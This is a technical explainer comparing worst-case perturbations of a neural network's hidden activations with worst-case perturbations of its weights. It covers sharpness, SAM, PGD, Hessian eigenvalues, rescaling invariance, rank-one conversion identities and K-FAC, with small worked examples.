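# Perturbing a Neural Network's Activations and Perturbing Its Weights: How the Two Measures of Fragility Relate

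## Two ways to perturb a network

A neural network is a chain of layers that pass vectors of numbers, called activations, from one to the next. Its output depends on the input and on the weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A network can classify nearly every test image correctly and still be fragile, meaning that a tiny, carefully chosen change inside it can ruin its answers. The two main ways to measure this fragility are to add a small harmful vector to the activations while keeping the weights fixed, and to make the most harmful small change to the weights while keeping the inputs fixed.

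The activation test comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. The weight test comes from research on generalization, meaning performance on data outside the training set. An old idea in that research is that a network generalizes better when its error stays low for all weights near the ones training found. Both tests perturb the same network and measure the same error. This raises the questions of whether the most harmful change to the activations is equivalent to the most harmful change to the weights, and whether a network that passes one test tends to pass the other.

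### A small network, layer by layer

A network with one hidden layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$ to give the pre-activation $a = W_1x$. It then applies a nonlinearity, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative entry with zero. The result, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, is the activation. A second matrix $W_2$ turns $h$ into the output, for instance one score per class. A loss function $\ell$ compares that output with the correct answer $y$ and returns a number that is higher for worse answers. In deeper networks, each layer's weights act on the previous layer's activation, so $a = Wh$. Training adjusts the weights to lower $L(W)$, the average loss over the $n$ training examples.

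For the activation test, cut the network at $h$ and write $g$ for everything downstream of the cut. Each example $i$ has its own activation $h_i$ and receives its own perturbation $\delta_i$, no larger than a budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g(h_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, built a training method around this maximization. They hypothesized that some failures are hard to trigger from the input but easier to trigger from a hidden layer, and they were not concerned with an attacker who can reach inside the model. They also note that a layer usually cannot produce every possible activation, so some perturbed activations correspond to no real input. A network can therefore fail the activation test in a way that no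 user could cause.

The weight test has one perturbation $V$, of the same shape as the weights, and every example has to live with it:

$$\max_{\|V\|\le\rho}\ L(W+V)$$

Subtracting the unperturbed loss $L(W)$ from the perturbed loss gives the increase in loss, which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) call sharpness in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. A network with low sharpness is called flat. In the activation test, the same subtraction measures how much perturbing the hidden activations increases the loss.

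### Searching for the worst change

Nobody can solve either maximization exactly for a deep network, because the loss is a complicated function of both activations and weights. The approximation that takes the least computation treats the loss as linear and uses the gradient, the vector of first derivatives, to find the direction that increases the loss most. If the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the perturbation is the gradient rescaled to length $\varepsilon$ or $\rho$. If the limit applies to each entry separately, every entry changes by the maximum amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. One backward pass gives the gradients for both activations and weights, so a single step of either test takes about the same amount of computation.

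Foret and colleagues made this single step the core of a training method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). With $w$ for all the weights in one vector and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L\!\left(w+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}\right)$$

SAM first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in a direction that increases the loss and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and takes a descent step using that gradient. Each update therefore takes two backward passes instead of one. Foret and colleagues found $\rho = 0.05$ a solid default, and the method lowered test error on a range of image benchmarks.

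A slope is a poor guide over longer distances, and projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for this by taking many small steps. Each one follows the current gradient and then, if the perturbation has left the budget, pulls it back to the nearest allowed point:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(\delta+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta\,\ell}{\|\nabla_\delta\,\ell\|}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the pulling back. (The name says descent because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.)

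Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested PGD on image inputs by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which suggests that PGD finds maxima about as bad as gradient-based methods can find. But pairs of the resulting perturbations were at angles close to 90 degrees, and some perturbations pointed slightly against the original gradient. So at realistic perturbation budgets, the worst loss may be well defined without there being a single worst direction to compare. These results are for inputs, and hidden layers may not behave the same way.

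PGD also works on weights with little change. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) ran Auto-PGD on the weights. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and two of the researchers had earlier designed it for attacking inputs. On the weights, it typically converged within about 20 steps.

### Where the gradient vanishes

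Training drives the average gradient toward zero, and at a minimum of the loss there is no slope left to follow. The loss can still rise steeply a short distance away, because it curves. To second order,

$$L(w+v)\approx L(w)+\nabla L(w)^{\top}v+\tfrac12\,v^{\top}Hv$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction along which the curvature has a single value, its eigenvalue. With the gradient gone, the worst direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, and a weight change of length $\rho$ raises the loss by about $\rho^2\lambda_1/2$. Away from a minimum the gradient term, about $\rho\|\nabla L\|$, dominates once the budget is small enough. As Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, worst-case sharpness at a small radius therefore measures different things depending on whether the network sits near a minimum. Setting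 the two terms equal puts the crossover at a budget of roughly $2\|\nabla L\|/\lambda_1$.

A network with two weights is enough to show this. Let the output be $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ and the loss half the squared error. Give it two training examples that share the input $x=1$ but have conflicting targets, 0.5 and 1.5. The best possible output is 1, which the weights $w_1=w_2=1$ produce. At these weights, the two examples' gradients are equal and opposite, so the average gradient is zero and SAM's uphill step has no direction to take. The Hessian is the 2×2 matrix with a 1 in every position. Its largest eigenvalue is 2, and the corresponding eigenvector raises both weights equally. Raising one weight slightly and lowering the other by the same amount barely changes their product, and the curvature along that direction is zero.

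Real Hessians are too large to write down, since a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Power iteration finds the top eigenvector without forming the matrix. It starts from a random vector $v$, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales the result to length one, and repeats:

$$v\leftarrow \frac{Hv}{\|Hv\|}$$

Each multiplication by $H$ stretches the component along the top eigenvector more than the others, until that component is nearly all that remains. (In the two-weight network, starting from a change to $w_1$ alone, the first multiplication already gives the top eigenvector's direction.) The product $Hv$ is the gradient of the single number $\nabla L^\top v$, with $v$ held constant, so ordinary backpropagation can compute it. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, a software library for such measurements, equate the computation required to one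 backpropagation, while *Taming Curvature* (2026) puts it at roughly two. As an example of typical settings, *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) uses 15 steps with a tolerance of $10^{-3}$.

The speed of power iteration depends on the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first, and the method works badly when the two are nearly equal. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports a case from 26 training runs in which the top eigenvalues formed a tight cluster. Power iteration averaged over the cluster and understated how far the sharpness lay above its theoretical threshold, so the measured sharpness depended on the choice of solver. When the top eigenvalues are nearly equal, many directions are also almost equally bad. PGD faces much the same problem with the scattered maxima that Mądry and colleagues reported.

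Even matrix-free methods take a lot of compute on large language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) describes direct measurement of the top eigenvalue as prohibitive at that scale and substitutes critical sharpness, which takes less compute, measuring it on models of up to 7 billion parameters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) instead estimates sharpness from the effect of weight perturbations. On Pythia-14m, a language model small enough to compute the top eigenvalue exactly, the estimate followed the true value closely throughout pretraining. This result is reassuring, but Pythia-14m is hundreds of times smaller than the models for which the estimate is needed.

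Just off a minimum, the gradient does not generally point along the top eigenvector, so a single gradient step cannot reliably replace power iteration. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, proved that penalizing the loss increase along the gradient favors minima whose *smallest* nonzero eigenvalue is low, whereas penalizing the true worst case favors minima whose largest eigenvalue is low. SAM is a special case because its update rule gradually aligns the gradient with the top eigenvector, so that late in training the first-order and second-order worst directions nearly coincide. The proof covers small $\rho$ and small learning rates, with gradients computed either on the whole training set or on one example at a time. The alignment need not hold for the mid-sized batches that people usually train with.

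### Budgets, sharing and random directions

Both tests leave some choices open, and the choices change the answer a good deal.

Limiting the size of a perturbation is harder inside a network than in an input image. A single limit makes sense for every pixel because pixels all have comparable ranges. The neurons of a hidden layer may not, so a perturbation of length 1 can be negligible for one neuron and very large for another. Casper and colleagues tried a distance that normalizes for this and saw no clear difference in their results. They also clipped perturbed activations to the range produced by the current batch of examples, to keep the search away from irrelevant activations. For weights, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) sets each layer's limit as a fraction of the size of that layer's weights, because weights differ too much in scale between layers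 for one fixed limit.

Another choice is whether each example gets its own perturbation. The activation test usually allows this, and the weight test usually does not. In the two-weight network, let the hidden activation move by up to 0.3. If the direction is chosen separately for each example, both errors grow from 0.5 to 0.8 and the average loss rises by 0.195. If both examples must share one direction, one error grows to 0.8 while the other shrinks to 0.2, and the average loss rises by only 0.045. The gap of 0.15 is entirely a first-order effect. At a minimum the *average* gradient is zero, but the gradients of single examples need not be, unless the network fits every example perfectly. So at the end of training, separate activation perturbations can still raise the loss to first order, while a weight perturbation can raise it only through curvature. Two networks could rank differently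 on the two tests for this reason alone.

Foret and colleagues define a middle ground, $m$-sharpness, in which each group of $m$ examples gets its own worst weight change. At $m=1$, every example gets its own weight perturbation, which is the closest a weight test comes to the usual activation test. In their experiments, $m$-sharpness predicted generalization better when $m$ was smaller.

A perturbation can also point in either the worst direction or a random one. Averaged over random directions of length $\rho$, the gradient term cancels, and the loss rises by about $\rho^2/2$ times the *average* eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) divided by the number of weights. In the two-weight network, the average eigenvalue is 1 and the maximum is 2. In a network with millions of weights, most of them in nearly flat directions, the maximum can exceed the average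 by orders of magnitude, so robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to a deliberate search. To separate the two cases, Casper and colleagues included a control trained under random hidden perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones.

### The rescaling objection

ReLU has a property that undermines the raw version of both tests. Doubling a positive pre-activation doubles the activation, and a negative pre-activation gives zero whether or not it is doubled. One can therefore multiply every weight in a layer by a positive number $\alpha$ and divide every weight in the next layer by $\alpha$ without changing the function the network computes. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that this rescaling changes the curvature of the loss but not its value. The first layer's block of the Hessian shrinks by a factor of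 $\alpha^2$, and the second layer's block grows by the same factor. Starting from any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, they could construct an equivalent network whose Hessian had a top eigenvalue as large as they liked.

Another of their arguments doesn't use the Hessian. If we shrink the first layer until its total size equals the budget $\rho$ and enlarge the second to compensate, the network's predictions stay the same. But a perturbation within the budget can now set the whole first layer to zero, which makes the network give the same output for every input. The rescaled network is therefore extremely fragile by the raw weight test.

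The table shows this calculation for the two-weight network and its two training examples. The networks in all three rows compute the same function, and the last two columns show increases in the average loss.

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Hidden activation | Top Hessian eigenvalue | Worst weight change of size 0.1 | Worst separate hidden changes of size 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.195 |
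| (3, 1/3) | 3 | 9.1 | 0.046 | 0.055 |
| (1/3, 3) | 1/3 | 9.1 | 0.046 | 0.855 |

Scaling the first layer up makes the network look about four times as fragile to weight changes and less than a third as fragile to changes in its hidden activations. Scaling it down makes the network look more fragile on both tests. If the perturbation budgets aren't adjusted for scale, rescaling can therefore make the tests agree or disagree without changing any prediction. Dinh and colleagues were objecting to the claim that flat minima generalize better, but they gave a similar warning about gradients with respect to the input, which depend on how the data is preprocessed. Hidden activations raise the same problem because a hidden layer's scale is just as arbitrary.

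The usual fix is to scale the budget with the weights. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, proposed adaptive sharpness, which in its simplest form measures each weight's change relative to that weight's size. With such a budget of 0.1, the increase is 0.011 in all three rows of the table. If the hidden activation can move by up to 30 percent of its value, instead of by a fixed 0.3, the increase is 0.195 in every row. Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, instead defined sharpness as the smallest Hessian trace that any rescaling of the layers can reach. For the two-weight network, that is 2 in every row. The layer-by-layer budget of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* also cancels the rescaling of whole layers, but not every rescaling of single neurons, which is why Kwon and colleagues rejected layer-wise normalization for their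 measure.

Adjusting sharpness for scale removes an artifact, but the adjusted measure may still fail to predict generalization. Kwon and colleagues found that raw sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.17 with the generalization gap, the difference between the loss on new data and on training data, while adaptive sharpness had a correlation of 0.64. Andriushchenko and colleagues later tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more modern models, including 56 vision transformers trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and found that its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. They also found that once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its output scores by a large constant pushes both the loss and the adaptive sharpness toward zero without changing any of its decisions, so they normalized the scores as well.

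Even with the scales under control, the two worst directions cannot yet be compared directly. A perturbation of a layer's activation has one entry per neuron and usually differs from example to example, while a perturbation of the weights has one entry per weight and is the same for all examples. Foret and colleagues remarked in passing that there is "some coupling" between perturbing activations and perturbing weights. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) goes further for a single layer, starting from an identity that converts one kind of perturbation exactly into the other.

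## One layer: converting an activation change into a weight change

A layer passes on only the product $Wh$, so two changes that alter this product in the same way have the same effect on everything downstream. If we add a vector $d$ to the activation $h$, the pre-activation grows by $Wd$. To get the same result by changing the weights, we need a matrix $D$ for which $Dh=Wd$. One such matrix is

$$D=\frac{(Wd)\,h^{\top}}{\|h\|^{2}}$$

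because $h^\top h=\|h\|^2$ cancels the denominator and leaves $(W+D)h=W(h+d)$. The identity is exact for changes of any size and for any network downstream, provided that $h$ is not zero. The matrix $D$ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, here $h$.

Many other matrices satisfy $Dh=Wd$, but none is smaller in Frobenius norm. Each row $r_i$ of a solution must satisfy $r_i\cdot h=(Wd)_i$, and only the part of the row that lies along $h$ contributes to this product. Any part perpendicular to $h$ makes the row longer and changes nothing. The shortest possible row is therefore $(Wd)_i\,h/\|h\|^2$, which is row $i$ of $D$. Since the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared row lengths, $D$ is the unique smallest solution, and its size is

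$$\|D\|_F=\frac{\|Wd\|}{\|h\|}$$

The longer the activation, the smaller the weight change that produces a given shift in the pre-activation.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues proved the same formula in *Learning without training* (2025) while studying in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In a transformer, attention mixes information between words and passes a vector to the next weight matrix. Adding examples to the prompt changes this vector by some $d$, and the corresponding weight change $D$ reproduces the effect of the examples without including them in the prompt. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the network with converted weights and no examples matched the intermediate outputs of the ordinary network with examples to within about $10^{-6}$. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit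 Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to other token positions and blocks, where the weight update still has rank one.

The conversion is also limited in transformers. Their skip connections add a layer's input directly to its output, so part of the effect of a change in $h$ bypasses $W$, and no change to $W$ can reproduce that part. For these networks, Dherin and colleagues need a vector update, similar to a bias change, as well as the matrix update.

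### One weight matrix for many inputs

The matrix $D$ above depends on $h$, so it converts the perturbation of one example only. Petzka and colleagues start from a multiplicative version that holds for every example at once:

$$W(h+Ah)=(W+WA)h$$

Here $A$ is a square matrix that acts on the activation. Each example gets its own perturbation $Ah$, but $A$ is the same for all examples. Setting $A$ to 0.1 times the identity lengthens every activation by 10 percent, which has the same effect as multiplying every weight in the layer by 1.1. If $A$ keeps one neuron's value and sets the rest to zero, it perturbs only that neuron, in proportion to its activation, so examples on which the neuron's activation is zero are unchanged.

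The rank-one identity is the special case $A=dh^\top/\|h\|^2$, which sends $h$ to $d$. The same matrix sends another example's activation $k$ to $d\,(h\cdot k)/\|h\|^2$, so that example also moves along $d$, in proportion to $h\cdot k$.

Petzka and colleagues use the identity to define feature robustness. A model is feature robust for a given $A$, which may not lengthen any vector, if perturbing the activations by $A$, scaled by any factor up to $\delta$, changes the average loss by at most $\epsilon$. They also proved that a suitable random choice of $A$ adds random noise around each activation, within a radius proportional to the activation's length. This lets them start from a property of the activations and derive relative flatness, a measure computed from the weights. But their result averages over random perturbations, whereas the activation test perturbs each example's activation in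 its own worst direction.

For arbitrary demands on many examples, Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, give the general answer. Place the activations of all the examples side by side as the columns of a matrix $R$, and the changes wanted in their pre-activations as the columns of $M$. The smallest weight change that satisfies $\Delta W R=M$ is

$$\Delta W^{*}=M R^{\dagger}$$

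where $R^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $R$, a generalized inverse that exists for every matrix. With one example, $R$ is the single column $h$, its pseudoinverse is $h^\top/\|h\|^2$, and the formula reduces to the rank-one identity. The proof also uses the same idea as before. Any two solutions differ by a matrix $Q$ with $QR=0$, and the smallest solution has no such component.

Evans and Tanner choose target outputs, find the pre-activations that would produce them, and take $M$ to be the difference from the current pre-activations. This requires the downstream layers to be locally invertible, so that nearby target outputs have pre-activations that produce them. ReLU is not invertible for negative values, but the theorem still applies if all the neurons involved are positive before and after the change, since ReLU then acts as the identity. Pooling layers also lose information because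 they merge several values into one. For these layers, one can choose any pre-activation that produces the right output, but the formula then gives an upper bound on the smallest weight change instead of its exact size.

The other condition for an exact solution is that the row space of $M$ lies inside the row space of $R$. This means that any linear relation among the examples' activations must also hold among the changes in $M$. For example, if $h_3=h_1+h_2$, any weight change moves the third pre-activation by the sum of the other two movements, so we can't choose all three independently. With 512 input neurons, a weight change can produce arbitrary pre-activation changes for at most 512 examples. Beyond that, the formula generally gives only a least-squares fit.

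Meeting the condition can still require a large weight change. Take a layer with one output neuron and two examples with nearly parallel activations, $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$. Moving the second example's pre-activation by 1 takes a weight change of size about 1 if the first example's pre-activation is free to move, but a change of $(0,10)$, which has size 10, if the first must stay fixed. The second change is so large because $R$ has a small singular value, and the pseudoinverse divides by it.

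The theorem also limits the rank of the weight change. If the target alters the outputs of $k$ examples and preserves the rest, $M$ has only $k$ nonzero columns, so $\Delta W^*$ has rank at most $k$. The rank of $\Delta W^*$ also cannot exceed the rank of $R$.

Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer classifier of points in the plane. For one point at a time, they trained a single layer to flip the predicted class, with a penalty to keep the weight change small. No change smaller than the predicted minimum flipped the class. The successful change closest to its predicted minimum was in the fourth layer, at 0.110 against 0.104. The test does not fully match the theorem, because the formula gives the smallest weight change that produces one chosen output, while an attacker who only wants a wrong answer can choose among many outputs. Evans and Tanner chose nearly the smallest change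 in the output scores that would flip the class. That choice also requires the smallest weight change in the last layer, but it may not in earlier layers.

A least-squares fit can be good enough in practice. Dherin and colleagues fitted one static weight change to the exact conversions for up to 100 different queries that shared the same prompt examples. The fit did poorly on new queries when it was based on only a few, but the gap between fitted queries and new ones narrowed steadily as more were included. They did this in a one-layer transformer on linear regression, a favorable setting for a single linear correction.

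### The worst direction for one example

So far, $d$ could be any perturbation. To find the most harmful one, let $g$ now stand for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pre-activation $a=Wh$, instead of for the downstream network. Raising the weight $W_{ij}$ by a tiny amount raises $a_i$ by $h_j$ times that amount, and so raises the loss by $g_ih_j$ times that amount. Collecting these products into a matrix gives

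$$\nabla_W\,\ell=g\,h^{\top}$$

The worst small weight change of size $\rho$ is this gradient rescaled to length $\rho$, and it moves the pre-activation by

$$\rho\,\frac{g\,h^\top}{\|g\|\,\|h\|}\,h=\rho\,\|h\|\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

So the worst weight direction is the outer product of the worst pre-activation direction, $g/\|g\|$, and the normalized activation, $h/\|h\|$. A weight change of norm $\rho$ in this direction moves the pre-activation by $\rho\|h\|$.

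The equivalence does not depend on the gradient. No weight change of size $\rho$ can move the pre-activation further than $\rho\|h\|$, and a rank-one change can reach every point within that distance. With the loss written as a function of the pre-activation, this means that

$$\max_{\|V\|_F\le\rho}\ \ell\big((W+V)h\big)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho\|h\|}\ \ell(Wh+\delta)$$

For one layer and one example, the two tests are therefore equivalent once the budget is converted, even if the perturbations are large and the network downstream is highly nonlinear. For example, the $m$-sharpness of Foret and colleagues, applied to a single layer with $m=1$, is exactly the activation test at the pre-activation, with each example's budget proportional to the length of its activation.

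The conversion rate depends on the norm. If each weight can change by at most $\rho$, each pre-activation can change by at most $\rho$ times the sum of the absolute values in $h$. To first order, the worst change moves each weight by $\rho$, with the same sign as the product of the corresponding entries of $g$ and $h$.

Curvature follows the same pattern. Let $G$ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pre-activation. A weight change $V$ moves the pre-activation by $Vh$, so its second-order effect on the loss is $\tfrac12(Vh)^\top G\,(Vh)$. There are no further terms, because the pre-activation is linear in $W$. If we stack the columns of $W$ into one long vector, the layer's block of the Hessian is

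$$H_W=hh^{\top}\otimes G$$

Here $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the second matrix. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting Hessian*, give the same formula with the factors in the opposite order because they stack the weights by rows.

The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are the products of the eigenvalues of its factors. The matrix $hh^\top$ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, $\|h\|^2$, so the top eigenvalue of the block is $\|h\|^2$ times that of $G$. The corresponding worst weight direction is $uh^\top/\|h\|$, where $u$ is the top eigenvector of $G$ and therefore the worst pre-activation direction.

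This accounts for the sharpness of the rescaled two-weight network with $w_1=3$ and $w_2=1/3$. The second weight multiplies an activation of 3, and $G=1$ when the loss is half the squared error, so the curvature along that weight is $3^2=9$, close to the full Hessian's top eigenvalue of 9.1.

### A worked example

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, an activation $h=(3,4)$, a gradient $g=(0.6,-0.8)$ and a weight budget of 0.1. The activation has length 5 and the gradient has length 1. The worst weight change is

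$$V=\frac{0.1}{5}\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.036&0.048\\-0.048&-0.064\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $V$ by $h$ gives $(0.3,-0.4)$, so the pre-activation moves by 0.5 in the direction of $g$, and the loss rises by about 0.5. An activation test that can move the pre-activation directly by up to 0.5 would produce the same change.

Suppose a different input produces the activation $h'=(4,-3)$, which is as long as $h$ and perpendicular to it. Then $Vh'$ is zero, so the weight change that does as much damage as possible to the first example has no effect on the second. As part of their theorem, Dherin and colleagues show that the smallest conversion preserves the original weights in all directions perpendicular to the activation.

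Next, add a second example with the same activation $h=(3,4)$ but a conflicting label that gives it the opposite gradient, $-g$. The two weight gradients are $gh^\top$ and $-gh^\top$, which average to zero, so no shared weight change raises the average loss to first order. Each example is still as fragile as before to a change in its own activation, like the conflicting examples in the two-weight network.

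### Perturbing the activation or the pre-activation

The equivalence so far applies to changes in the pre-activation $Wh$, but many activation tests perturb $h$ instead. The gradient with respect to $h$ is $W^\top g$ by the chain rule, and the worst perturbation of $h$ is a rescaling of that vector. It changes the pre-activation by a multiple of $WW^\top g$, which points along $g$ only if $g$ is an eigenvector of $WW^\top$.

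Suppose the layer in the example has weights that double the first input and copy the second. Then $W^\top g=(1.2,-0.8)$, and changing $h$ in this direction moves the pre-activation in the direction $(2.4,-0.8)$, about 35 degrees away from $g$. This direction is less harmful than $g$ per unit of distance, but the larger weight moves the pre-activation farther. The worst perturbations of $h$ and of the weights can therefore move the pre-activation in different directions, even for a single example. The rank-one identity still converts the perturbation of $h$ into a weight change, but not into the worst weight change of that size. Curvature behaves the same way. For a linear layer, the Hessian with respect to $h$ is $W^\top GW$, and $W$ need not map its top eigenvector to the direction of $G$'s top eigenvector.

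It also matters whether the perturbation is added before or after the ReLU. If a neuron's pre-activation is well below zero, small changes to it or to the weights that produce it leave the output at zero. A perturbation added after the ReLU can still make the output nonzero. It should be compared with changes to the next layer's weights, which multiply that output, rather than with changes to the weights that feed the neuron.

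### What changes with a dataset

When many examples share one weight change of size $\rho$, the largest first-order increase in their average loss is $\rho$ times the norm of the average gradient. The square of that norm is

$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_ih_i^{\top}\Big\|_F^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\,(g_i\cdot g_j)\,(h_i\cdot h_j)$$

Two examples reinforce each other if their gradients and their activations both point in similar directions, or both point in opposing directions. They cancel if the gradients point in similar directions and the activations in opposing ones, or the reverse, as with the conflicting labels above.

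Examples with perpendicular activations do neither, but they still have to share one weight change of limited size. In the worked example, suppose the input with activation $(4,-3)$ also has a gradient of length 1, in any direction. The best shared weight change of size 0.1 then raises the average loss by about 0.35, whereas a separate change of that size for each input would raise it by 0.5. For 100 examples with perpendicular activations of equal length and gradients of equal length, the best shared change raises the average loss by only a tenth as much as separate changes would. A low result on the weight test can therefore occur because the layer represents its inputs very differently from one another, even if no single input is robust.

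A weight change can move an activation of length 10 twice as far as one of length 5, while an activation test with a fixed budget moves both equally far. Long activations therefore have more influence on the worst weight direction. This difference disappears if each example's activation budget is proportional to $\|h_i\|$, or if a layer normalizes all its inputs to the same length.

If an activation change $d$ satisfies $Wd=0$, the pre-activation stays the same however large $d$ is, so the converted weight change $D$ is zero. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls these perturbations harmless. For a layer with $n$ inputs, they form a space of dimension $n$ minus the rank of $W$, so a layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs has at least 502 linearly independent harmless directions.

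Chen and colleagues tested such perturbations on images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As they enlarged the perturbations 32-fold, the typical change in the network's output stayed below $10^{-14}$, which is rounding error. Adversarial perturbations over the same range of sizes changed the output by 5.5 to 11.3. Nonlinear layers can make additional changes harmless, though invertible functions such as the sigmoid do not. A change has no effect on the output of ReLU if it keeps a negative value negative, of softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) if it adds the same constant to every score, or of max pooling if it leaves the largest value in each window the same.

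These harmless directions distort random tests much more than worst-case ones. In the layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs, a random perturbation of $h$ has on average at least 98 percent of its squared length in them. The gradient $W^\top g$ has no component in these directions, so a gradient-based search for the worst activation change puts none of the perturbation there.

If the rows of $V$ are perpendicular to every activation $h_i$ in the dataset, then $Vh_i=0$ for every example and the loss does not change. For instance, if a neuron in the previous layer is off for every example, changing the weights applied to its output has no effect. But a new input may well have an activation that is not perpendicular to the rows of $V$, and the same weight change can then alter the network's output.

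### When the curvature factorizes

Over a dataset, the layer's block of the Hessian is an average of Kronecker products:

$$H_W=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_ih_i^{\top}\otimes G_i$$

An average of products like this does not generally have a top eigenvector that pairs one pre-activation direction with one activation direction. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, replaces it with a product of averages:

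$$H_W\approx\Big(\frac1n\sum_i h_ih_i^{\top}\Big)\otimes\Big(\frac1n\sum_i G_i\Big)$$

Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, derive both forms and explain why the approximation is attractive. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a block with a trillion entries, and the two factors together have two million. (K-FAC usually approximates the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, a relative of the Hessian that leaves out the curvature of the network itself. For a single layer of a ReLU network, the two blocks are equal.)

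If the K-FAC approximation holds, the top weight direction for the whole dataset is $\bar u\,\bar v^\top$, where $\bar u$ is the top eigenvector of the average $G_i$ and $\bar v$ is the top eigenvector of the average $h_ih_i^\top$. To second order, $\bar u$ is also the worst direction for perturbing the pre-activations when all examples share the same perturbation. So under K-FAC the worst weight change again corresponds to an activation perturbation, but one common to all examples, whereas the usual activation test perturbs each example separately.

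The approximation is exact when there is only one example, or when either $G_i$ or $h_ih_i^\top$ is the same for every example. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) gives deep linear networks with a Gaussian likelihood (squared error) as an exact case. $G_i$ is the same for every example in this case because the loss is squared error and the downstream layers are linear.

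In general, K-FAC requires the products of activations to be independent of the products of gradients. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) notes that this is a weaker requirement than independence of the activations and gradients, which does not hold. It also cites Martens and Grosse's finding that the error is small when the joint distribution is close to Gaussian. But *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025), following Martens and Grosse, warns against expecting the approximation to be tight.

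Two examples are enough to make the K-FAC approximation fail. Suppose the first has activation $(1,0)$ and a loss that curves only along the first pre-activation, while the second has activation $(0,1)$ and a loss that curves only along the second, both with curvature 1. Averaged over the two examples, the true top eigenvalue is 0.5, but K-FAC gives a curvature of 0.25 in every weight direction, including some in which the loss is flat. K-FAC averages the activations and the curvatures separately, which loses the information about which activation occurs with which curvature. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loss of information in real networks, where weights that rarely activate may also rarely receive large gradients.

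Real networks depart from independence to varying degrees. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) compares pairs of Fisher matrices, another relative of the Hessian, for the output layer. It defines a correction factor that equals 1 under independence. On a vision transformer, the factor ranged from 0.35 to 1.11.

Hong and colleagues separated errors in K-FAC's eigenvalues from errors in its eigenvectors, using small networks trained on images of handwritten digits. They measured how well each approximate inverse undid the true Hessian. In an eight-layer network, wrong eigenvalues accounted for 60 percent of the total error after 10 passes through the data and 41 percent after 1,000. Wrong eigenvectors within the layers' blocks accounted for 30 percent and then 51 percent, though the total error had shrunk by the later measurement. The rest came from ignoring interactions between layers and from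 replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. The eigenvectors matter more for the direction of the worst weight change, and K-FAC's eigenvectors matched the true ones less well in deeper networks.

The top few eigenvectors may fit the pairing better than the rest. Wu and colleagues computed them for individual layers of several image classifiers and reshaped each one into a matrix with the same shape as the weights. These matrices were close to rank one, as the pairing predicts. They counted a matrix as close to rank one if its largest singular value was well over half its Frobenius norm. This criterion is fairly loose, since at exactly half, the other components would hold three quarters of the squared norm.

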